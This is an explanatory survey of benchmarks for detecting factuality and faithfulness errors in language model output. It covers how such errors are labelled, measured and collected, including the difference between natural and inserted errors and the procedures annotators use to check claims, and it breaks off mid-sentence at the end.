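# Benchmarks for sentence-level factuality and faithfulness errors in language model outputs

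## What a factuality or faithfulness label says

Language models write fluent text whether or not the content is right. Researchers measure how often the content is wrong with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use single statements collected from model output. A statement is a sentence or shorter piece of output that can be true or false, which excludes greetings and questions. Human annotators or software label each statement as correct or incorrect, or as supported or unsupported by a document the model had to work from.

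A label's meaning depends on what the annotator checked. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) tested models that compress a BBC news article into a single line. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, had won his party's primary for the London mayoral race. A GPT model trained for the task produced a headline about Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election.

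Two people can correctly list different errors in the same headline if one checks its factuality and the other its faithfulness to the article. Someone checking factuality with a search engine would find no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin and no Labour bid by Goldsmith, but would confirm that the year, 2016, is right. Someone checking faithfulness with only the article would also reject Goldwin and the Labour bid, but would have to reject "2016" as well, because the year appears nowhere in the text.

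The person with the search engine was checking factual correctness, which is whether a statement agrees with the world, as far as evidence can establish this. The person with the article was checking faithfulness, which is whether a particular source that the model received (the supplied source) supports the statement, whether or not that source is right. Factual correctness also depends on the date, and the formal definition in *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) puts a time index on world knowledge for this reason. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was correct when the data ended but became false in the summer of 2024.

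A benchmark's title is a poor guide to whether it covers factuality or faithfulness. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) calls both properties "factuality", one with respect to a given context and the other with respect to world knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms synonyms.

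### Contradicted, or merely unsupported

In Belikova and Rykov's terms, a statement is supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. "2016" was undetermined because nothing in the article confirmed it or ruled it out. The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" make a similar distinction. In the now usual wording of Ji and colleagues, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones can be neither confirmed nor contradicted by it. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If a source discusses the prospects of a COVID-19 vaccine and the summary adds that China has already begun clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic. Such an addition may be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that true additions can make a text more informative.

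Maynez and colleagues had defined the two types of error slightly differently. For them, an intrinsic error misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. This difference can change which label an error gets. Another of their models called Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the model recombined terms from the article. But by their own account, the article only fails to confirm that Khan had been mayor, so the phrase looks extrinsic under the later wording.

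Other papers change the meaning of "extrinsic" further. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) reserves it for output that neither the source nor external knowledge can verify. "2016" would then no longer count as extrinsic, since anyone can look it up. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for output that the input either contradicts or fails to support. Counts of extrinsic errors from these papers are therefore not comparable.

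A reader most needs to know whether a label records contradiction or only lack of support. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, stress that lack of support is the weaker finding. Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they reuse data. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators compare claims with Wikipedia and label them as supported, refuted, or not enough information. One of their test cases was the claim that Shakira is Canadian. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the instructions favoured "not enough information". *TRUE* (2022), a collection of consistency datasets in a common format, kept FEVER's supported claims as "consistent" and relabelled all the rest "inconsistent", which gives the Shakira claim the same label as a claim that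 Wikipedia refutes.

### The word "hallucination"

Most of this literature calls these errors hallucinations, a loose term for false or unsupported model output. Ji and colleagues trace the term to computer vision, where it described useful invention, such as filling in missing parts of an image. In machine translation it came to mean output unrelated to the source sentence, and in summarisation it meant unsupported words, whether true or not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) write in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the term spread to false statements in general as models began to answer questions without a source document. Although the older sense remained in use, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that recent work on large language models used the term only for non-factual or unverifiable statements.

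Liu and colleagues describe a test case in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might not, because it is true.

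Papers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in finding such errors, annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. They labelled a wrong answer that admitted doubt as an ordinary error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that everyone should separate the two, because an unhedged error gives the reader no cue to check. They examined 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

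*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "faithfulness hallucination" unusually, to mean an answer that misreads the question, with no supplied document involved. Some papers don't name the evidence annotators used. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination, most of them in tasks such as summarisation where annotators compare output with the input. Only seven papers checked output against external knowledge. For 11 papers, the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against.

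### Scoring the writer and scoring the detector

Researchers use labelled statements to score the model that wrote them and detectors, which are systems that predict which statements are wrong or unsupported.

To score models on the text they write, testers give every model the same prompts, label the outputs and report the share that pass. Testers must label each new model's outputs because they are new text. Cheng and colleagues test both factuality and faithfulness this way. Their Parametric benchmark has short factual questions that a model must answer from memory, and their Grounding benchmark requires long answers confined to a given document. Among the 2025 models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on Parametric, against 63.2% for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Grounding, the newer model scored lower, 69.0% against 74.2%, and the difference exceeded the stated margins of error. Averaging the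 two scores would hide that the newer model recalled more facts but kept less strictly to its document.

Testers score a detector by running it on a fixed set of statements with gold labels, the labels the benchmark treats as correct, and counting how often its verdicts match. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) describes a software framework with one module for testing detectors and another for testing the language models that write the text. It notes that output from the language model tests, once checked by humans, can be used to test detectors.

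The jobs also depend on each other. Labelling by hand is slow, so Cheng and colleagues use judge models, which are language models prompted to give the label. A judge model is a detector, and its errors change the writers' scores, so the paper also compares its judges with human annotators.

### The measures

Suppose a benchmark holds 200 statements, 40 of them with a gold label of "error", and a detector flags 50.

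| | Gold label: error | Gold label: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the statement | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Detector passes the statement | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

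Plain accuracy here is 170 out of 200, or 0.85, but a program that flags nothing would reach 0.80. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detector's success rates on the two columns. The detector scores 0.75 on the errors and 140/160, or 0.875, on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 0.81. The program that flags nothing gets 0.50. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) ranks its detectors by balanced accuracy. It also warns that a sample in the right-hand column, with a gold label of "no error", may still contain an error of a type that the dataset's annotators were not looking for.

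Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the detector and the gold labels, corrected for chance. The detector flags 25% of statements and the gold labels mark 20% as errors. If the two were independent, they would agree on "error" 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and on "no error" 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80), or 65% in all. They actually agree 85% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

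F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If correct statements are the positive class, the table above gives a precision of 140/150, a recall of 140/160 and an F1 of 0.90 for the same detector on the same data. Cheng and colleagues report F1 both ways for the judge that looks for contradictions in answers about images. It is 86.3% when answers without a contradiction are the positive class and 70.1% when answers with one are. More than a third of the contradictions the judge flagged were absent from the human labels.

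F1 also depends on how common errors are. The detector in the table catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 12.5% of error-free statements. If it did the same on a benchmark where half the statements contain errors, its precision would rise to 0.86 and its F1 to 0.80, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.81. Error rates differ by that much in practice. Among the answers that Valjakka and colleagues labelled by hand, 72.3% of those to HotpotQA questions contained an error, compared with 30.3% for TriviaQA.

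Kappa is also used to compare two human annotators. Valjakka and colleagues had two people label the same 300 answers independently and obtained a kappa of 0.81. *Halluscoring 2026* reports values between 0.94 and 0.98. High agreement shows that both people applied the rule in the same way, but not that the rule was good or that another team would have chosen it. Many studies give no agreement figure. Schmidtová and colleagues found none in 27 of the 64 evaluations they examined.

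### From human-written claims to model output

The method of labelling single statements came from fact-checking. A 2014 collection held 106 claims from fact-checking websites, and a later one held 12,800 from the site PolitiFact but no evidence in a form that software could use. In 2018, Thorne and colleagues released a collection of 185,445 claims. People wrote all of them by altering sentences from Wikipedia, for example by negation or substitution, and annotators then labelled each claim without seeing the sentence it came from. Five annotators labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two labellers. Two years later, Maynez and colleagues examined machine-written text in a similar way. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators read four summaries by models and one by a journalist, and marked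 the words that the article didn't support. Between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained unsupported words, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries, presumably because journalists add background they know to be true. For the best model, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and a further 7.8% were unfaithful but judged true by all three annotators, a requirement that keeps the second figure low.

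*TRUE* brought the two lines of work together in 2022 by giving fact-checking data and labelled model output the same pair of labels. Later benchmarks used the output of large general-purpose models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* describes two of the sets now in common use, RAGTruth and FAVABench. RAGTruth holds responses from six models to question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks, with annotations wherever a response conflicts with the supplied source or goes beyond it. FAVABench holds responses from ChatGPT and Llama models, in which people marked the spans (the exact words) that were wrong. *SHAM-Bench* appeared in October 2026 and pools existing human-annotated sets into one test for detectors. Those sets follow different guidelines on what to mark and where a marked passage should end. Its builders believe that the ranking of detectors holds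 in aggregate despite these differences, but concede that some of the errors in their data differ significantly from those that modern models make.

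## Natural errors and errors inserted on purpose

A benchmark for detectors needs statements that contain errors. Its builders can collect natural errors by letting a model do an ordinary task and labeling what it writes, or they can create inserted errors by using a person, a rule or a model to make correct material false. Belikova and Rykov add a "semi-natural" category for errors that a model makes itself, but under conditions that testers arranged to provoke them. TruthfulQA, a question set that Bang and colleagues describe, would fit this category because people commonly get its questions wrong.

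### Ways of inserting an error

The least expensive way to insert errors is with a set of rules. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a detector called FactCC to check summaries of news articles. Their software took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and replaced a name or number with another from the same article. A $12.6 million lien became a $3.45 million lien, and the football coach Guy Luzon became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Other rules swapped pronouns or added "not" after an auxiliary verb. For examples without errors, the software kept the original sentence or translated it into another language and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. This produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them false.

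Kryściński and colleagues used the altered sentences only for training. They took the 503 test sentences from summarisation systems and labelled them themselves. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on these sentences. The same underlying model, trained instead on FEVER's human-written false claims, reached 52%, barely above chance. The altered sentences were presumably better training data because the researchers had modelled their rules on mistakes they had seen summarisers make. But natural errors can be harder to imitate. One article reported that, according to police, Nyia Parler's quadriplegic son had been left in the woods, and a summariser merged mother and son into "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler". Most of FactCC's failures were on common-sense errors, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with rules.

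Benchmarks still use swapping, though a prompted model can now make the swaps. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which concerns plain-language summaries of biomedical text, gives a model a similar list of changes and adds some for verbs, such as replacing "killed" with "saved".

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write whole false answers. Each prompt contained a question, a passage, the right answer and an instruction to write a plausible but wrong answer by one of four methods, such as contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question. In the prompt's worked example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question and was then prompted to choose the more plausible one. Together with similar prompts for dialogue and summarisation, this produced 30,000 false texts, each paired with a correct one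 from an existing dataset. The false texts were labelled as errors because ChatGPT had been instructed to write errors, not because a person had read them and found one.

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) uses inserted errors to test models that generate text, rather than models that detect errors. Its method, FACTOR, starts with a true sentence from a corpus, such as one about a man called Donne who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after completing an earlier term of office. A model then generates false variants, for example that he took the post in 1987, declined it, or took it before completing his term. Software discards variants that don't contradict the original or that read much less fluently. The model under test receives the text that comes before the sentence and assigns a probability to the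 original and to three variants. It passes if it gives the original the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word). Guessing would score 25%. The models tested had up to 66 billion parameters, and the best scored 58% on Wikipedia and 68% on news.

Two later benchmarks falsify individual claims. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) built LLM-Oasis (*Truth or Mirage?*) by extracting claims from Wikipedia, falsifying some of them, and generating pairs of texts, one factual and one not. Human annotators checked the quality of the data and created a test set. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, started from well-rated, human-written answers on Reddit's science forum r/AskScience. A model picked a fact and either negated it or replaced a term, for example "your DNA" with "your RNA". Annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent and false and the error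 was marked in the right place. In the final batch of 400, only 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. A benchmark built without this check may therefore contain many "errors" that are garbled or not errors.

### Collecting natural errors

Natural errors are labeled after the text is written, so annotators have to read all of it, including the majority that is fine. For a separate part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues had three people label each of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses. The annotators found errors in 977 of them, or 19.5%. For example, they marked an error in ChatGPT's response to a request for the oldest photo of a cat, which described an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon".

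The errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are also natural. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+ from 3,224 answers by three models to questions with a supplied source. Human annotators found 35% of the answers unfaithful.

### The same detectors on both kinds of error

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on HaluEval's inserted errors and on the two natural sets, using only question-answering items. The detectors included Mistral-7B, a small open model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples from each benchmark in turn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they only prompted.

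| Detector | Measure | HaluEval (inserted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | ROC-AUC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ROC-AUC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector's F1 is almost perfect on inserted errors and mediocre on natural ones. The natural scores are slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test data. But F1 rises with the share of items that contain errors, which is half in HaluEval, 29% in RAGTruth's question-answering set and 35% in TRIVIA+. ROC-AUC does not depend on this share. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen error-free answer, with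 ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level.

After this correction, the fine-tuned detector still scores higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but the prompted model does not (0.815 against 0.825). Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that inserted errors are much easier for some detectors to find, but not their broader conclusion that such errors are easier to detect in general. Those detectors include the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with new answers from a model and has a ROC-AUC of about 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.58 on RAGTruth.

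The benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to the origin of their errors. HaluEval's sources have a median length of 321 characters, against 2,800 in TRIVIA+. Length explains little of the gap, since the fine-tuned detector reached only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ items with sources under 1,000 characters. HaluEval's question-answering set is several times larger, at 20,000 items, so the detector probably had more examples to learn from, and the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

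The score is most likely near-perfect because the correct and false answers came from different writers. HaluEval's correct answers come from HotpotQA, an existing question set, while ChatGPT wrote all the false ones following a few fixed patterns. A detector can learn to recognise ChatGPT's answers without checking them against the passage. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the correct ones, while the natural errors were mixed in among correct answers. In the natural-error data, the same models wrote both the correct and the false answers while attempting the same task.

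HaluEval's errors are still not obvious to a reader. In 2023, ChatGPT itself, with no special training, classified only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 79.4% on the natural responses, but marking every response as error-free would have scored 80.5%, so the higher score does not show that natural errors are easier to detect.

Errors made by rule can be recognizable in a different way, because replacing a name with a random one from the same article often produces an improbable phrase, such as "coach Bordeaux". *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether language models score a correct summary above one with a FactCC-style alteration. GPT-Neo, with only 1.3 billion parameters, scored the correct summary higher in 88% of cases for swapped numbers and 99% for swapped pronouns.

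Inserted errors also vary a great deal. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examined detectors that measure how close an answer is in meaning to its source. The detectors flagged no correct answers when the false answers were taken from other questions, but they flagged every correct answer on HaluEval. Both sets contain inserted errors, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request. The paper nonetheless describes the first set's hallucinations as synthetic and HaluEval's as "real".

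Some inserted errors are hard for strong models to detect. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.67 on ReFACT and at most 60% accuracy on LLM-Oasis. In ReFACT, the false answer differs from the correct one only where the model changed it, so the writing style offers few clues. But GPT-4o was only prompted on ReFACT, and a detector fine-tuned on the benchmark might still learn a shortcut. On *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, however, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of those made by altering an entry but only 66% of those a language model had generated.

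A detector trained on inserted errors might miss natural ones, but *HalluPeer* (2026) offers some evidence against this. Its detectors were trained on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews for one machine-learning conference, then tested on 1,161 genuine reviews for another, in which annotators had found 20 errors by the reviewers. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. The training clearly carried over, although these errors were made by humans rather than a model, and with so few cases the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 85%.

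### What inserted errors still offer

Inserted errors take little work to produce, and their locations are known. The software that built FactCC's training data recorded which words it changed, and Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version that highlights the suspect words. With natural errors, annotators have to decide where each error begins and ends.

Inserted errors also let the tester control which facts are tested. Muhlgay and colleagues argue that checking only what a model writes on its own mostly tests common facts, because models tend to produce those. With FACTOR, the tester picks the corpus and can include rare facts. There is some evidence that the results carry over to free writing. Muhlgay and colleagues had people annotate 1,200 model-generated passages and looked at cases where FACTOR ranked models differently from perplexity, a standard measure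 of how well a model predicts text. In those cases, FACTOR's ranking matched the human judgments better.

Inserting errors on purpose makes it possible to control how much an answer is corrupted, which is hard to do with natural errors and useful for testing factuality metrics. *Can We Trust the Judges?* corrupts correct answers by known amounts and checks whether factuality scores fall accordingly. The factual correctness metric in RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, tracked the amount of corruption better than judge models did.

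### Selecting the hard cases

Collections of natural errors also aren't random samples of model output, because labelling is expensive and builders look for text that is likely to contain errors or be difficult. Li and colleagues began with 52,000 user requests and had ChatGPT answer each three times. They kept the 5,000 requests whose three answers were least alike, on the theory that a model's answers differ more when it is making things up. The 19.5% error rate therefore probably overstates how often ChatGPT erred on ordinary requests at the time.

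For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues compared a large commercial model's answers with the short correct answers stored with the questions. They kept questions where the word-overlap score (ROUGE) was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then put the same questions to two smaller models. This filter may leave out subtle errors, since an answer with one wrong digit can share most of its words with the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but report that their detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap. However, they compared answers scoring below 0.01 with answers scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, all of which had passed the filter, so this comparison does not measure how detectors would do on the answers the filter removed.

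To select difficult examples for *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors over summaries by ten models and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After further cleaning, 660 summaries remained. Tested against the human labels, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where 50% is chance.

Those scores are low partly because of how the summaries were selected. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50% however good they are. All five detectors used for selection were also among the twelve tested. But three versions of MiniCheck, which was not used for selection, scored only 50% to 55%, so the cases seem to be hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings, both of detectors and of the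 models that wrote the summaries, may not hold for ordinary summaries. The same caution applies to their error rates, such as the finding that 39% of GPT-4o's summaries had a clear and unwelcome error.

### How common the errors are

Origin and selection together determine how frequent errors are in a benchmark. *SHAM-Bench* reports the share of words inside a marked error for each set it pools, and these shares vary widely.

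| Source of the examples | Task | Examples | Words marked as wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarisation | 900 | 3.0% |
| RAGTruth | Text from structured data | 900 | 4.0% |
| RAGTruth | Questions with a supplied source | 875 | 4.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Machine translation | 479 | 13.6% |
| FAVABench | Open questions | 261 | 14.2% |
| FaithBench | Summarisation | 745 | 15.4% |
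| HalluEntity | Biographies | 152 | 22.7% |
| Mu-SHROOM | Open questions | 154 | 32.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Summarisation | 1,995 | 46.6% |

The summaries in the last row make up 31% of the benchmark. They come from Maynez and colleagues' data, and the systems that wrote them predate today's large language models. The summaries average about 20 words, so one invented detail takes up a large part of the text. The annotation guidelines also differ, so the table does not rank tasks or models by reliability.

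Differences this large in error frequency greatly change a detector's precision. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong words and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. In 1,000 words from the RAGTruth summaries, about 30 are wrong and 970 are correct. The detector flags 27 of the wrong words and 97 of the correct ones, so its precision is 27/124, or about 22%. In 1,000 words from the older summaries, 466 are wrong and 534 are correct. The detector flags about 419 of the wrong words and 53 of the correct ones, so its precision is about 89%. Its F1 is 0.35 on the RAGTruth summaries and 0.89 on the older ones.

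A program that flags every word would have an F1 of about 0.64 on the older summaries but about 0.06 on the RAGTruth summaries. Flagging too much therefore lowers a detector's score far more on the RAGTruth summaries than on the older ones.

Errors can be even rarer in practice. If the 20 errors in *HalluPeer*'s genuine reviews were in 20 different reviews, fewer than 2% of the reviews contained one. At a false-positive rate of 22.1%, the detector that missed nothing would also flag about 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

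## Checking a statement against the world

An annotator who is given no source must find evidence before judging whether a statement is factually correct. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) recorded each step of this work for 94 answers, most of them by ChatGPT. Ten students and researchers familiar with fact-checking did the labelling in pairs. At each step, the two annotators worked alone, then compared results and discussed their differences until they agreed. A third person helped settle the judgments about evidence, and the team discarded cases that stayed in dispute.

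These ChatGPT answers are atypical because the team looked for ones likely to contain errors. It began with mistakes that users had posted online and its own questions that had produced errors. It then added answers to questions from an existing set, keeping only answers in which an automatic checker found support for fewer than 20% of the claims. The checker was much too harsh, as annotators found errors in only 24 of the 55 answers from this second group in the final data.

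### From an answer to a claim

The paper's worked example is an answer about Canada. According to one sentence, Canada is a constitutional monarchy and, as such, does not have a king. The annotator sees the question, the full answer and a list of atomic claims that ChatGPT drafted, and can edit the list. The sentence can become two claims, that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and that it has no king. This split removes the words "as such" and their mistaken suggestion that constitutional monarchies don't have kings.

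How finely to split a sentence into claims is partly a matter of taste. Under the guidelines, annotators should not break the date of the 2021 Capitol riot into one claim about the year and another about the day. ChatGPT and the annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of the 277 sentences with something to check, and ChatGPT split more finely in 48 of those 66.

Each claim must also make sense alone. The second half of the original sentence is "it does not have a king", so the annotator has to replace "it". If "it" means Canada, the claim was true for 70 years under Elizabeth II, but if "it" means a constitutional monarchy in general, the claim is false at any date. The answer also describes Elizabeth as queen of "15 other Commonwealth realms". Dropping "other" leaves Canada out of the count, so the rewritten claim needs either 16 realms or 15 besides Canada.

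The annotator next decides whether the claim is worth checking and labels it as a factual claim, an opinion, not a claim, or something else, such as a disclaimer that opens with "As a language model". Common knowledge, such as the sun rising in the east, needs no check. Fact-checkers of political speech usually ask whether the public would want to know if a claim is true. Wang and colleagues assume that people who ask a model a question care about every factual claim in the answer. As a result, 661 of the 678 claims went on to the next step. The rest were 16 opinions and one non-claim.

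### Finding and weighing evidence

For each remaining claim, software wrote search queries, ran them through Google and showed the annotator the five passages it ranked as most relevant. About 62% of these passages had nothing to do with the claim. The annotators could settle 439 claims from the passages but had to search for evidence on the other 222 themselves.

False claims needed this extra search more often than true ones (76 of 159, or 48%, compared with 125 of 472, or 26%), presumably because few web pages deny things that never happened. A procedure that stopped at the first five passages would therefore leave a larger share of false claims than of true ones unresolved.

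The annotator marks each passage as fully supporting the claim, partly supporting it, refuting it or irrelevant. A passage that describes Elon Musk as chief executive of SpaceX only partly supports the claim that he is its founder, chief executive and chief engineer. To refute a claim, a passage must contain a clearly opposite fact. A passage that neither supports nor contradicts the claim is marked irrelevant. The passages come from search results, which vary in quality. For a claim about which bodies in the solar system have land, one passage came from a Reddit discussion of a video game, in which a player argued that Neptune technically has a surface.

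When passages conflict, annotators weigh how many support each side and how reliable the sources are. They correct the claim only if the evidence against it is stronger, so a tie leaves it unchanged. They can judge a claim true, false or not enough evidence, and 30 claims received the last verdict. Even with software, checking an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. In an early trial without it, checking an answer of about 400 words took more than four hours.

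### Three shorter procedures

Three other sets from 2023 shorten this process in different places.

| Data | Units labelled | Labels | Units not labelled true, accurate or supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 661 claims | True, false, not enough evidence | 29% |
| FELM, world-knowledge part | 532 text segments | True, false | 28% |
| SelfCheckGPT biographies | 1,908 sentences | Accurate, minor inaccurate, major inaccurate | 73% |
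| FActScore biographies | About 17,000 claims | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | 29% to 57%, depending on the system |

FELM's annotators labeled segments of an answer, often whole sentences, and attached an error type and reference links. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that the annotators were experts and also explained the errors. It adds that two-thirds of the prompts are tasks such as school mathematics problems and requests for recommendations or writing, so only part of FELM tests knowledge of the world. *OpenFactCheck* counts 385 true segments, 147 false segments and no unknown ones in that part. FELM's error types include faulty reasoning and irrelevance, so a segment can be marked as an error without stating a false fact.

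For *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 topics, mostly people. To avoid very obscure topics, they chose from the longest fifth of the articles in their source. Annotators graded each sentence by the severity of its errors. A "major inaccurate" sentence is entirely made up and unrelated to the topic, while a "minor inaccurate" one contains something false but is still about the topic. A sentence with one wrong date can therefore get the same grade as one with four wrong facts.

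Only 201 of the sentences had a second annotator. Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three grades and 0.748 for accurate against inaccurate, so some of the disagreement was only about severity. When the two annotators disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse grade, which makes sentences with two annotators more likely to count as inaccurate than sentences with one. Later studies often combine the two inaccurate grades. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), for example, follows earlier studies in doing this and reports 1,392 "nonfactual" sentences and 516 factual ones.

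*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks claims against English Wikipedia instead of the open web. Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted lists of the claims in the biographies, one group of freelancers corrected the lists, and another group checked the claims, at about $4 per biography. The FActScore, a measure for long answers, is the share of claims that are supported. Min and colleagues chose to measure whether a source that readers trust supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true in general, although nobody had told the models to rely on Wikipedia.

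Two freelancers labelled the same 10% of the data and agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. If they cover all three labels, and both freelancers used each label at its overall rate, the kappas would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

A claim can be labeled "not supported" for several reasons. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims by PerplexityAI and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. One of the 13 said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, which was after the paper came out. Another seven counted as errors only because Wikipedia didn't mention them. For example, PerplexityAI credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. This omission is good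 evidence against the claim, since an article on a film usually lists its cast. Omission is much weaker evidence against another of the seven, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities. Annotators could also miss facts that Wikipedia does contain. They rejected a true claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because the newspaper's page mentions this but his own page doesn't.

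### The third label

In FEVER, Thorne and colleagues used a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out. Annotators judged this only against a copy of Wikipedia, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) dates to 2017. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and the sentences are often on different pages.

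A claim can thus get the third label because Wikipedia lacks the information or because the annotator missed it. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which reports on a competition using the data, acknowledges that annotators had put speed ahead of completeness. When competitors' systems found evidence missing from the original data, the organisers had it annotated and added it to the test set.

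In Factcheck-Bench, 30 claims remained undecided after annotators searched for evidence by hand. Most of these claims concerned specialist subjects, such as genes and black holes, or details that few people know, such as a company's revenue. Labeling them "false" would mean only that the annotators had failed to find evidence.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the third label "undecidable". The benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and software extracts and labels the claims in each answer. Suppose it finds 25 claims in an answer and labels 19 supported, 2 unsupported and 4 undecidable. The answer scores 19/25, or 76%, if undecidable claims count as failures, and 19/21, or 90%, if they are left out.

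Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the first method to compare models. To choose the prompts, they used a different formula that gives undecidable claims half weight:

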